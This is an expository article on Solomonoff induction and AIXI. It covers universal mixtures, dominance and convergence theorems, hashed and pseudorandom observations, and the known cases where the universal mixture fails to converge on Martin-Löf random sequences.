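# How Solomonoff induction and AIXI handle incompressible and hashed observations

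## Universal mixtures, AIXI and hash functions

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor that follows it considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next observation by a weighted average. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that adds decisions to these predictions by choosing the action with the highest expected reward under a similar average over possible environments. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal induction combined with optimal decision making, an idea that AIXI attempts to formalize. No computer can run either one exactly, but they serve as ideals for studying prediction and action without limits on computing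 time.

Cryptographic hash functions are a difficult test for ideals such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI. A hash function turns a file into a short string of bits in microseconds, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. The string looks patternless to anyone with limited time, even though a short program produces it. Whether the two methods can handle such data depends on what they average over and on whether the programs in that average have a time limit.

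### Predictors and log loss

The observations are bits that arrive one at a time. A sequence predictor is a rule that gives, after every finite string of bits, a probability for each possible next bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines it as a function from finite binary strings to probability distributions over 0 and 1. Multiplying the predictions along a string $x$ gives the probability $\mu(x)$ of the string as a whole. A function $\mu$ that arises this way is a probability measure: it gives the empty string probability 1, and it splits the probability of each string between its two continuations,

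$$\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x).$$

The simplest example is the uniform measure, which describes a fair coin and gives every string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$.

Log loss scores a predictor by the probability $p$ it gave to each bit that arrives. The loss on that bit is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit if $p$ was 1/2, 10 bits if $p$ was 1/1024, and 0 if $p$ was 1. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss of a predictor $\mu$ over the first $n$ bits, written $x_{1:n}$, is $-\log_2\mu(x_{1:n})$, where $\mu(x_{1:n})$ is the probability it gave to the whole string. The regret of one predictor relative to another is the difference between their total losses, so it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the string.

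### Kolmogorov complexity

"Shorter program" needs a definition too. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer that can simulate every other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$:

$$K(x)=\min\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. Most strings have no such shortcut, and a count shows why. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits and there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand compresses by more than 10 bits. (For infinite sequences, the matching notion is Martin-Löf randomness.)

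Changing $U$ changes $K$ by at most a constant, because one universal machine can simulate another using a program of fixed length. Sterkenburg warns that this constant matters, because for any given string, one can choose two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as one likes. No program can compute $K$ in general. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for $x$, but it cannot confirm that it has found the shortest, since some shorter candidates may still be running.

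### The universal mixture

Let $U$ now be a machine that reads its program from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, without ever erasing one. Feed it fair coin flips instead of a program. The universal mixture $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. A particular program of length $\ell(p)$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

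where $x*$ means "$x$, followed by anything or nothing", and the sum counts a program only if no shorter beginning of it already yields $x$. To predict with $M$, divide: the probability that bit $b$ follows $x$ is $M(b\mid x)=M(xb)/M(x)$.

These probabilities can sum to less than one. Some program prints 0110 and then runs forever without printing anything more. It adds its weight to $M(0110)$ and adds nothing to $M(01100)$ or $M(01101)$, so a little probability leaks away at that point. $M$ is therefore only a semimeasure, a function $\nu$ on strings that satisfies the conditions on a probability measure with inequalities in place of equalities:

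$$\nu(\text{empty string})\le 1,\qquad \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x).$$

There is a second way to write $M$, and most proofs use it. The input of a universal machine begins with a description of some other machine, and whatever follows goes to that machine as its own input. If the description has $k$ bits, coin flips spell it out with probability $2^{-k}$, and the later flips then produce a sample from the semimeasure that the described machine computes. Drawing from $M$ thus amounts to drawing a hypothesis first and data from that hypothesis afterwards, which is how the proof in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* runs. In symbols,

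$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the hypotheses. The weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$ up to a constant factor, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$. The hypotheses here are all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise. Sterkenburg presents a representation theorem according to which the coin-flip construction and the weighted sum pick out the same class of functions, as long as one allows every universal machine on one side and every computable choice of weights on the other.

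Solomonoff also described a mixture over only the well-behaved computable measures, which would be cleaner than one that includes hypotheses that may stop predicting. The problem with the cleaner mixture goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at every step and then choosing a bit to which it gave at most one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step, so no computable predictor learns all computable sequences. It follows that no program can list all the computable measures, because no program can tell in general which candidates will keep predicting. Programs that may stop producing output are easy to list. Including them gives a class that contains its own universal mixture, and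 a program can at least approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever one of them prints $x$.

Sterkenburg points out that the escape is only partial. Predictions are ratios of two values of $M$, and he proves that no program approximates these ratios from below. A procedure exists whose estimates converge to the right prediction, but it gives no bound on the error of the current estimate.

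Opinions differ on what the leak means. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out two readings: the missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends, or it is a defect of the predictor, which has hypotheses on its hands that fail to deliver a prediction. Sterkenburg finds the first reading strained, since one could always encode the end of the sequence in the bits themselves. The usual repair, which Solomonoff proposed, rescales at every step. The normalised mixture $\overline M$ gives the empty string probability 1 and then follows

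$$\overline M(xb)=\overline M(x)\cdot\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

If $M$ assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1, the normalised mixture $\overline M$ assigns 2/3 and 1/3, which preserves their ratio. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, by induction on length, that normalising never lowers a string's probability: $\overline M(x)\ge M(x)$ for every $x$. Any upper bound on the log loss of $M$ therefore also holds for $\overline M$. However, programs can approximate $\overline M(x)$ only in the limit, whereas they can approximate $M(x)$ from below.

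### Dominance and what follows from it

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of its terms. Applied to the mixture, this gives

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu'}w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(x)\;\ge\; w_\nu\,\nu(x)\qquad\text{for every hypothesis }\nu\text{ and every string }x.$$

That line is the whole proof of dominance: $M$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives it. Take minus the logarithm of both sides and dominance becomes a statement about log loss,

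$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu},$$

where the last term is $K(\nu)$ up to a constant. Against a hypothesis of weight $2^{-300}$, the mixture pays at most 300 bits extra. This covers the first thousand observations and equally the first trillion. The inequality holds on each individual sequence, whatever process produced it, with no averaging and no assumption that the hypothesis is true.

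Since the limit does not grow with the number of observations, the excess per observation shrinks to zero. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states this for the case where the hypothesis is the true source. A specialized predictor can still beat the mixture by a bounded total amount on the sequences it is suited to. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of all zeros. A machine that can print only zeros incurs no loss on it, while $M$ incurs some because it has to keep some probability on the other continuations.

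The provable guarantees depend less on simplicity than the usual talk of Occam's razor suggests. Sterkenburg argues that they come from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. The preference for short programs affects the size of the constant, which may be 300 bits for one hypothesis and 30,000 for another.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, from 1978, turns the limit on log loss into a claim about the predictions themselves. Suppose the data come from a measure $\mu$, and suppose $\mu$ is computable. Write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$ and $\mathbf E_\mu$ for the average over sequences drawn from $\mu$. Then, up to an additive constant that depends on the universal machine,

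$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E_\mu\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Dominance implies that the total expected extra log loss of $M$ over $\mu$ is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural units. At each step, the expected extra loss in natural units is at least twice the expected squared gap between the two predictions. The expected sum of the squared gaps is therefore finite, so with $\mu$-probability 1 the gaps tend to zero and the predictions of $M$ converge to the true probabilities.

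The result is easier to picture for a deterministic source, such as the binary digits of π, an example from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). If the hypothesis that prints these digits has weight $2^{-300}$, then $M$'s total log loss over the infinite sequence is at most 300 bits. Each time $M$ gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least 1 bit to that loss, so this can happen at most 300 times.

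The theorem bounds the total error but does not say when the errors must end. A source that prints zeros for a billion steps and then switches to something else can be described in a few dozen bits, and $M$ will probably mispredict at the switch. The theorem requires only that $\mu$ be computable, with no limit on computation time, so it also covers a source whose next bit takes $2^{512}$ steps to compute.

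### AIXI

Prediction alone involves no choices. Hutter's agent model adds them. In each cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment answers with a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. The agent acts first and perceives second, and either side may take the whole history into account. (Hutter writes $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts.)

The mixture changes accordingly. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads the actions and writes the percepts, and it may read $a_k$ but no later action before it writes $e_k$. The chronological mixture adds up the programs that would have answered the given actions with the given percepts:

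$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Everything to the right of the double bar is an input. $\xi$ assigns no probability to actions, so an action sequence has no complexity cost. An agent could choose between two buttons by a million coin tosses, and the shortest program for the environment would be no longer than if it had pressed the same button a million times. Only the percepts need explaining, given the presses. (A joint mixture, which predicts actions and percepts together, does charge for the actions.)

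AIXI plans up to a last cycle $m$, its horizon, and chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

with the actions and percepts before cycle $k$ held at their actual values. The formula is easiest to read from the right. At the last cycle, for every history that could have led there, find the action with the highest average reward under $\xi$. Step back one cycle, assume that best last action, average over the percepts that might come in between, and find the best action there. Carry on back to the present. The sums stand for what the environment does and the maxima for what the agent does.

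Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and the programs that match the history so far fall into two groups. The first has three quarters of the remaining weight and predicts a reward of 1 for button A and 0 for button B. The second has the other quarter and predicts 0 for A and 2 for B. The expected reward is then 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so AIXI presses A, even if the second group happens to be right.

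Dominance still holds after this change, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states it separately for each action sequence. The convergence argument also applies to the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes; the actions are, in Hutter's phrase, "pure spectators". However, we cannot infer how AIXI plays a game from a theorem about log loss. Hutter concedes that no useful guarantee on reward follows from $K(\mu)$ alone. An agent that never presses B gets no data on what B does, so it can predict excellently along the path it takes and still miss a better one.

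### Hash functions

A hash function is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. The standard example is SHA-512. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), a United States federal standard, specifies it as one of a family of algorithms for computing a condensed representation of a message. SHA-512 accepts any message shorter than $2^{128}$ bits and returns a 512-bit output, which is always the same for the same message.

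A preimage of an output $h$ is any input that the function maps to $h$. There are $2^{1024}$ inputs of 1,024 bits and only $2^{512}$ outputs, so an output has on average $2^{512}$ preimages of that length alone. Finding even one by hashing candidates until one produces $h$ takes on the order of $2^{512}$ attempts, or about $10^{154}$, and nobody has published a practical method for the full function.

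In theoretical cryptography, a function is one-way if it is fast to compute and every fast randomised algorithm, given the output for a random input, has only a negligible chance of finding a preimage. "Fast" means that running time grows at most polynomially with input length. SHA-512 is a single function with outputs of fixed length, so the definition applies to it only by analogy. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A hash is also hard to invert only if its input is hard to guess. For example, a four-digit PIN can be recovered from its hash in at most 10,000 tries.

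Inverting SHA-512 is hard because of the time it takes. A program that hashes every string in order until one gives $h$ will find a preimage whenever one exists, and it is barely longer than SHA-512 itself. The sum that defines $M$ weights this program by its length alone, so its weight would be the same if it ran in a second.

### Three kinds of data that look alike

An observer who can run only fast programs could receive bits from three sources. The first tosses a fair coin. The second takes a fixed secret 256-bit string $s$, computes the SHA-512 hash of $s$ with 1 appended, then with 2 appended, and so on, and prints the hashes end to end. Its output is pseudorandom, meaning that a short program produces it but no known fast test distinguishes it from coin tosses. This relies on the unproved assumption that hash outputs look random. One-wayness, also unproved, is not enough, because a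 function can be hard to invert even if all its outputs begin with a zero. The third source repeatedly tosses a coin 512 times, prints the tosses, and then prints the SHA-512 hash of $s$ with those tosses appended. Half of its bits are truly random, and the other half are determined by those bits and $s$.

Suppose the programs for the second and third sources are each 10,000 bits long, including $s$. The constant bound on extra log loss then gives the figures for $M$ on the first million bits, ignoring small constants.

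| Source | Complexity of the first million bits | Log loss of the fast observer | Log loss of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Hashes of a secret and a counter | at most about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | at most about 10,000 |
| Coin tosses, each block followed by its keyed hash | about 510,000 | about 1,000,000 | at most about 510,000 |

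The fast observer has the same loss in every row. If the third source hashed the tosses without $s$, an observer who thought to try SHA-512 would find the rule immediately, so how hard this kind of data is to predict depends on the rule.

Hutter expects ordinary experience to resemble the third source. An agent's inputs contain noise from quantum mechanics, chaos or imperfect humans, so their complexity grows in proportion to their length. But he assumes that the noisy world follows simple computable rules, so the probability distribution behind the inputs has a far shorter description than the inputs do. Solomonoff's theorem uses the complexity of the distribution, $K(\mu)$, which does not increase however much noise the inputs contain.

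## Prediction on sequences with no pattern

Fair coin tosses have no pattern to learn, so the best prediction for each bit is 1/2. The universal mixture $M$ includes the uniform measure, which makes this prediction. Dominance therefore guarantees a constant $c>0$ such that $M(x_{1:n})\ge c\,2^{-n}$ for every string, and $M$'s total log loss on any $n$ bits is at most $n+\log_2(1/c)$. The examples below use $c=2^{-10}$, so the bound is $n+10$ bits.

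Those ten extra bits also limit how often $M$'s predictions can be far from 1/2. For tosses of a fair coin, Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum of squared gaps between $M$'s probability of a 0 and 1/2 to $\tfrac12\ln(1/c)$, or about 3.5 when $c=2^{-10}$. A gap of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect at most about 350 tosses in an infinite run to have a gap of 0.1 or more. Hutter and Muchnik (2006) proved in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that the sum is exponentially unlikely to exceed its expected bound by a large amount. Their inequality puts the chance of 5,000 or more tosses with gaps that large below one in 20,000.

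These figures describe a typical run of the coin. They do not show whether $M$'s predictions approach 1/2 on every individual sequence with no pattern. Answering that question first requires defining "no pattern" for a single sequence.

### Martin-Löf randomness

A fair coin is as likely to produce a million zeros as any other specific string of a million bits, so probability alone does not separate random-looking sequences from orderly ones. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. One such test, based on the law of large numbers, requires the share of ones to approach one half.

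Leonid Levin found an equivalent criterion in 1973 that uses $M$ itself. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin if there is a constant $C$ such that $M(x_{1:n})\le C\,2^{-n}$ for all $n$. Together with dominance, this confines the ratio between $M$ and the coin to a fixed range:

$$c\;\le\;2^{n}M(x_{1:n})\;\le\;C.$$

The left inequality holds on every sequence and means that $M$'s cumulative log loss never exceeds the coin's by more than $\log_2(1/c)$ bits. The right one limits how far $M$'s loss can drop below the coin's, to at most $\log_2 C$ bits, and holds only on random sequences. On a sequence of all zeros, $M(x_{1:n})$ stays above a positive constant, so its ratio to the coin's probability grows like $2^n$ and no $C$ is large enough. The smallest value of $\log_2 C$ that works for a sequence is its randomness deficiency.

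*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives a third formulation, in terms of compression. A sequence is random for a fair coin exactly when it is incompressible, meaning that the shortest program whose output begins with $x_{1:n}$ has length $n$, up to a constant that does not depend on $n$. Levin's criterion can use any universal mixture, since any two dominate each other. A fair coin produces a random sequence with probability 1.

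The definition extends to any computable measure $\mu$ by replacing $2^{-n}$ with $\mu(x_{1:n})$. For example, typical sequences from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten compress to about 0.47 bits per toss but no further, and they are random relative to that coin.

### A sequence that always takes the less likely bit

Suppose an adversary knows the exact values of $M$ and builds a sequence $\beta$ to defeat it. At each step the adversary picks the next bit that $M$ considers less probable, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. This looks like the worst possible data for $M$.

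The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2. Multiplying over the first $n$ steps gives $M(\beta_{1:n})\le 2^{-n}$. That is Levin's criterion with $C=1$, so $\beta$ is random. Dominance supplies the other side:

$$c\;\le\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}2\,M(\beta_t\mid\beta_{<t})\;\le\;1.$$

At step $t$, $M$'s log loss exceeds the coin's by $-\log_2\big(2M(\beta_t\mid\beta_{<t})\big)$ bits. This excess is never negative, because no factor in the product exceeds 1, and the excesses add up to at most $\log_2(1/c)$, which is ten bits. Because their sum is finite, the excesses tend to zero, so $M(\beta_t\mid\beta_{<t})$ tends to 1/2. The other bit's probability lies between $M(\beta_t\mid\beta_{<t})$ and $1-M(\beta_t\mid\beta_{<t})$, so it tends to 1/2 as well.

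Each step at which $M$ gives the actual bit a probability of 0.49 or less uses up at least 0.029 of the ten bits, so the infinite sequence can contain at most 343 such steps. For a probability of 0.45 or less, the maximum is 65.

If the predictor must name a bit at each step instead of giving a probability, and it names the one that $M$ considers more likely (1 in a tie), it is wrong every time. After a million bits it has made a million errors, while $M$'s log loss is between 1,000,000 and 1,000,010 bits. Always answering 0 would have produced only about half as many errors, because $\beta$ obeys the law of large numbers and so about half of its bits are zeros.

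An error count gives a wrong guess made at probability 0.500001 the same weight as one made at 0.99, whereas under log loss the first is barely worse than a guess at 0.5. Nearly all the errors on $\beta$ are of the first kind. A predictor that must name each bit can stop the adversary from exploiting these near-ties by tossing a coin whenever $M$'s two probabilities are close, because the adversary cannot predict the toss.

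Even after a million misses, $M$ does not learn to expect the opposite bit, because no hypothesis in the mixture predicts $\beta$ in this way. If a program could print $\beta$, it would have some fixed weight $w$, and $M(\beta_{1:n})$ would be at least $w$ for every $n$. But $M(\beta_{1:n})$ is at most $2^{-n}$, which eventually drops below $w$. So $\beta$ is not computable, and no program can follow its pattern of always taking the bit to which $M$ assigns the lower probability.

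### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's argument against Carnap applies the same construction to a computable predictor, whose total loss then grows without limit. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the next bit a probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being 1 after $n$ bits, $k$ of them ones. Both bits are equally likely at first, so the adversary picks 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the adversary picks 1, which makes both bits equally likely again. The result is the simple sequence 010101…, on which Laplace's rule loses at least one bit at every step. $M$'s total loss on the same sequence stays below a small constant.

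The same happens to every computable predictor $p$, because adding a few lines to $p$ gives a program for the adversary. Hutter extends the argument to predictors whose probabilities a program can compute only to within some error $\varepsilon$. The adversary picks the bit with the lower approximate probability, so $p$ gives that bit a probability of at most $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $(1/2+\varepsilon)^n$. Therefore, no predictor of this kind dominates all computable measures.

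| | Adversary against $M$ | Adversary against a computable $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting sequence | random, not computable | computable |
| Log loss on the first $n$ bits | between $n$ and $n+10$ | at least $n$ |
| A hypothesis that suits the sequence | fair coin, loss $n$ | the program that prints it, loss 0 |
| Extra loss relative to that hypothesis | at most 10 | at least $n$ |
| Errors when naming the likelier bit | $n$ | $n$ |

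$M$ escapes Putnam's diagonal argument only because it is not computable. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to prove that no program approximates $M$'s next-bit probabilities from below. Suppose a program did. A second program could then print ones until the first confirms that $M$'s probability of another 1 exceeds one half, print a 0, and repeat these two steps forever. The confirmation must eventually come, because the all-ones sequence is computable and $M$ learns it. The resulting sequence is computable, yet $M$ gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below one half. This contradicts $M$'s convergence on computable sequences.

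Anyone using $M$ in practice must stop approximating it at some point and issue a prediction. As Sterkenburg notes, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. Moving to a larger class does not help either, because Hutter proves that no semimeasure that programs can approximate in the limit dominates all measures of that kind.

### How predictions can fail to settle

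$M$'s predictions tend to 1/2 on $\beta$ because its excess loss over the coin is never negative there and the running total stays within a fixed range. On most random sequences, the excess loss is negative at some steps, those where $M$ gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2. The running total still stays within a fixed range, but gains and losses could cancel forever without getting smaller.

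A mixture of two hypotheses can do this. Suppose one coin lands on 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, each has a weight of 1/2, and the sequence is 010101…. The mixture starts by giving a 1 probability 1/2. The first 0 favours the first coin by three to one, so the probability of a 1 falls to 3/8. The next 1 gives the coins equal weight again. The predictions keep alternating between 1/2 and 3/8 and never approach the first coin's 1/4. Yet the mixture's total loss never exceeds the first coin's by more than 0.585 bits, because it loses that much relative to the coin at each 0 and recovers it at each 1. If we apply Levin's criterion with this mixture in place of $M$, then 0101… counts as random relative to the first coin.

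Hutter proved that a mixture over a countable class of biased coins converges on all sequences that are random by the mixture's own standard if the biases are dense, but fails to converge on some of them if the biases leave a gap. $M$ has a far richer set of hypotheses and easily learns 0101…, so it was plausible that $M$ could not fail in this way.

### The Hutter–Muchnik sequence

For some time, the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, contained a proof that $M$ converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether the result was true, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that the proof had a loophole. The proof could not be repaired, because in 2004 Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on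 Individual Random Sequences*, constructed a random sequence and a universal mixture that does not converge on it.

Their sequence $\alpha$ resembles $\beta$, but the rule that builds it uses the probability of the whole prefix rather than of each single bit. The $n$-th bit is 0 if $M(\alpha_{<n}0)\le 2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. Suppose $M(\alpha_{<n})\le 2^{-(n-1)}$. If the 0 branch has more than $2^{-n}$ of that, less than $2^{-n}$ remains for the 1 branch, so $M(\alpha_{1:n})\le 2^{-n}$ whichever bit is chosen. By induction this holds for every $n$, so $\alpha$ is random. Unlike with $\beta$, $M$ may give a single bit of $\alpha$ a probability above 1/2, as long as the probability of the whole prefix stays at or below $2^{-n}$.

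The sequence $\alpha$ can be read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. A program can approximate this fraction from below, because estimates of $M$ from below only rise and a higher estimate never moves the fraction down. The mixture therefore includes a hypothesis $\nu$, the uniform measure restricted to fractions smaller than $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is exactly 0.101 in binary, or 5/8, then $\nu$ has a total probability of 5/8, with 1/2 on fractions that begin with 0 and 1/8 on fractions that begin with 1, so it predicts a first bit of 1 with probability (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5. After a 1, every fraction below 5/8 continues with a 0, so $\nu$ predicts 0 with certainty.

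The same holds along the whole of $\alpha$. The hypothesis $\nu$ gives every 0 a probability of 1 and every 1 a probability below 1/2. Its total probability therefore doubles relative to the coin's at each 0 and falls relative to the coin's at each 1. Whenever a 1 comes next, the two totals are back within a factor of two of each other, so the data never rule out $\nu$.

Hutter and Muchnik then blended $\nu$ with an arbitrary universal mixture:

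$$M'=\tfrac{8}{9}\,\nu+\tfrac{1}{9}\,M.$$

The blend is universal because it gives every string at least a ninth of the probability that $M$ gives it. $M'$ gives a probability of at least 2/3 to each 0 in $\alpha$ that comes directly before a 1. About a quarter of the positions in a random sequence are like this, so the predictions of $M'$ do not converge to 1/2. The total log loss of $M'$ still stays within a constant of the coin's, as it must on any random sequence.

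Hutter and Muchnik also have a proof that needs only an arbitrarily small admixture, so the result does not depend on giving such an odd hypothesis a weight of 8/9, which may look contrived. The proof uses a semimeasure $q$ whose ratio to the coin keeps switching between 1/2 and 1 along $\alpha$. If $M$'s predictions converge on $\alpha$, the change in $M$'s own ratio to the coin from one step to the next shrinks to zero. Adding a little of $q$ makes the ratio keep jumping forever, though by less than $q$'s ratio does. So either $M$ or the blend fails to converge, but the proof does not establish which.

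### Every universal mixture fails somewhere

That left open whether some choice of weights could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that for every universal mixture, whatever its weights, there is a random sequence on which its predictions do not converge. The sequence is again $\alpha$, built from that mixture.

They begin with an easier theorem about both possible next bits. One hypothesis in the mixture copies $M$, except that it gives a 1 at position $n$ no probability until it has confirmed that $M$ gives the alternative, a 0 in that position, a total above $2^{-n}$. Along $\alpha$ this hypothesis always matches $M$, so its share of the mixture stays at its initial weight $w$. But wherever $\alpha$ has a 0, the hypothesis gives a 1 no probability at all, and the missing probability leaks out of the mixture. $M$'s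 two next-bit probabilities then sum to at most

$$1-w\,M(1\mid\alpha_{<n}).$$

Since the fair coin also keeps some weight in the mixture, $M(1\mid\alpha_{<n})$ never drops below some positive constant. The two probabilities therefore sum to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many steps, so they cannot both tend to 1/2.

This theorem alone would allow $M$ to be right about the bits that occur and wrong only about the others. Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem rules that out by showing that the probabilities of the actual bits of $\alpha$ do not tend to 1/2 either. Their proof is by contradiction. If these probabilities did tend to 1/2, removing half of $\nu$'s weight from the mixture would make it predict the last 1 of each run with a probability above 1/2 by a fixed margin, because $\nu$ does badly on ones. A program could use this to recognise where some of the runs end.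 A description of $\alpha$ could then leave out the zeros that end those runs and save a fixed fraction of its length, infinitely often, which is impossible because $\alpha$ is incompressible.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers weighted sums over all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below. Some universal semimeasures are not of this form, and Lattimore and Hutter left open whether any of them converges on every random sequence. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), extends the Hutter–Muchnik argument and one of Lattimore and Hutter's from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition. Sterkenburg notes that for any two different universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

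### Mixtures that converge on every random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik also found mixtures that do converge, by including fewer hypotheses. The first, $D$, averages over only the computable measures, like the cleaner mixture Solomonoff described. For every computable measure $\mu$, the predictions of $D$ converge to those of $\mu$ on every sequence that is random relative to $\mu$. But no program can list the computable measures, and Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that no program can approximate $D$, even in the limit.

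Their second mixture, $W$, avoids this problem. Its hypotheses are either proper measures or functions that behave almost like a measure up to some finite length and give probability zero to all longer strings. A program can list all of these, so $W$, like $M$, can be approximated from below. On long strings, the hypotheses of the second kind contribute nothing, and $W$'s predictions approach those of $D$. The hypothesis $\nu$ that caused the problem has a total probability below 1, so $W$ includes it only up to a finite length.

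However, $W$ is not universal. It dominates every computable measure but not every semimeasure that programs can approximate from below, and $M$ is one that it does not dominate. The known guarantees on how fast $W$ converges are also weaker than those for $M$. If $\mu$ is number $k$ in a list of the candidate hypotheses, the bound on $M$'s expected total error grows with $\log k$, but the bound for $W$ grows with $k$. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any rate at which $W$ approaches $D$ on individual random sequences.

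### Why this does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The set of random sequences and the set of sequences on which $M$ converges both have probability 1, but neither has to contain the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that $M$ merges with every computable measure with probability 1, but not on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Conversely, Hutter and Muchnik show that for every universal $M$ there are computable measures to which $M$ converges on sequences that are not random relative to those measures.

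No program can print $\alpha$, since it is incompressible, but a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could compute it. Sequences that are random even when tests can use this oracle are called 2-random, and a fair coin produces one with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure that programs can approximate from below converges on all 2-random sequences. The failures therefore occur only on sequences that pass every computable test but have a regularity that a test using the oracle could detect. Every computable source produces $\alpha$ with probability zero, because such a source can give positive probability to an individual infinite sequence only if that sequence is computable.

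Convergence also does not ensure that $M$'s relative error is small for rare events. The theorem concerns the difference between $M$'s probability and the true one, which can vanish while their ratio grows without limit. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the source outputs a 1 at step $n$ with probability $1/(2n^3)$, and it outputs zeros forever with probability about 0.45. Along that all-zero sequence, $M$'s probability of a 1 falls no faster than $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. Both probabilities tend to zero, but $M$ overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$.

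## Computable patterns among unpredictable bits

A sequence can follow a simple rule at some positions and no rule at the others. In 00 11 00 00 11 00…, for example, each bit at an even position repeats the bit before it, while the bits at odd positions can be anything. In 2009, Hutter listed as an open problem whether Solomonoff's mixture learns such rules too. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that the normalised mixture $\overline M$ does, but the unnormalised mixture $M$ may not.

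Many classification tasks can be written as a sequence in which inputs alternate with labels. For example, a learner sees an image of a handwritten character, guesses which letter it is, finds out the answer, and moves on to the next image. The label may follow from the image by a fairly simple rule even if no simple rule produces the images.

### What Solomonoff's theorem does not cover

Solomonoff's theorem applies if the odd bits come from a fair coin. Tossing a coin and printing each result twice defines a computable measure with a short description, so with probability 1 the predictions for the even bits converge to certainty. If the $n$-th odd bit instead records whether the $n$-th computer program halts, the theorem does not apply, because no program can compute these bits and the source is therefore not computable.

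The theorem can also be too weak to help when a computable source exists, because its bound depends on the complexity of the whole source. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of a learner that sorts video files into colour and black-and-white films. The rule that separates them should be fairly easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films may be very complex, and the bound on the mixture's errors includes the complexity of both the rule and the distribution.

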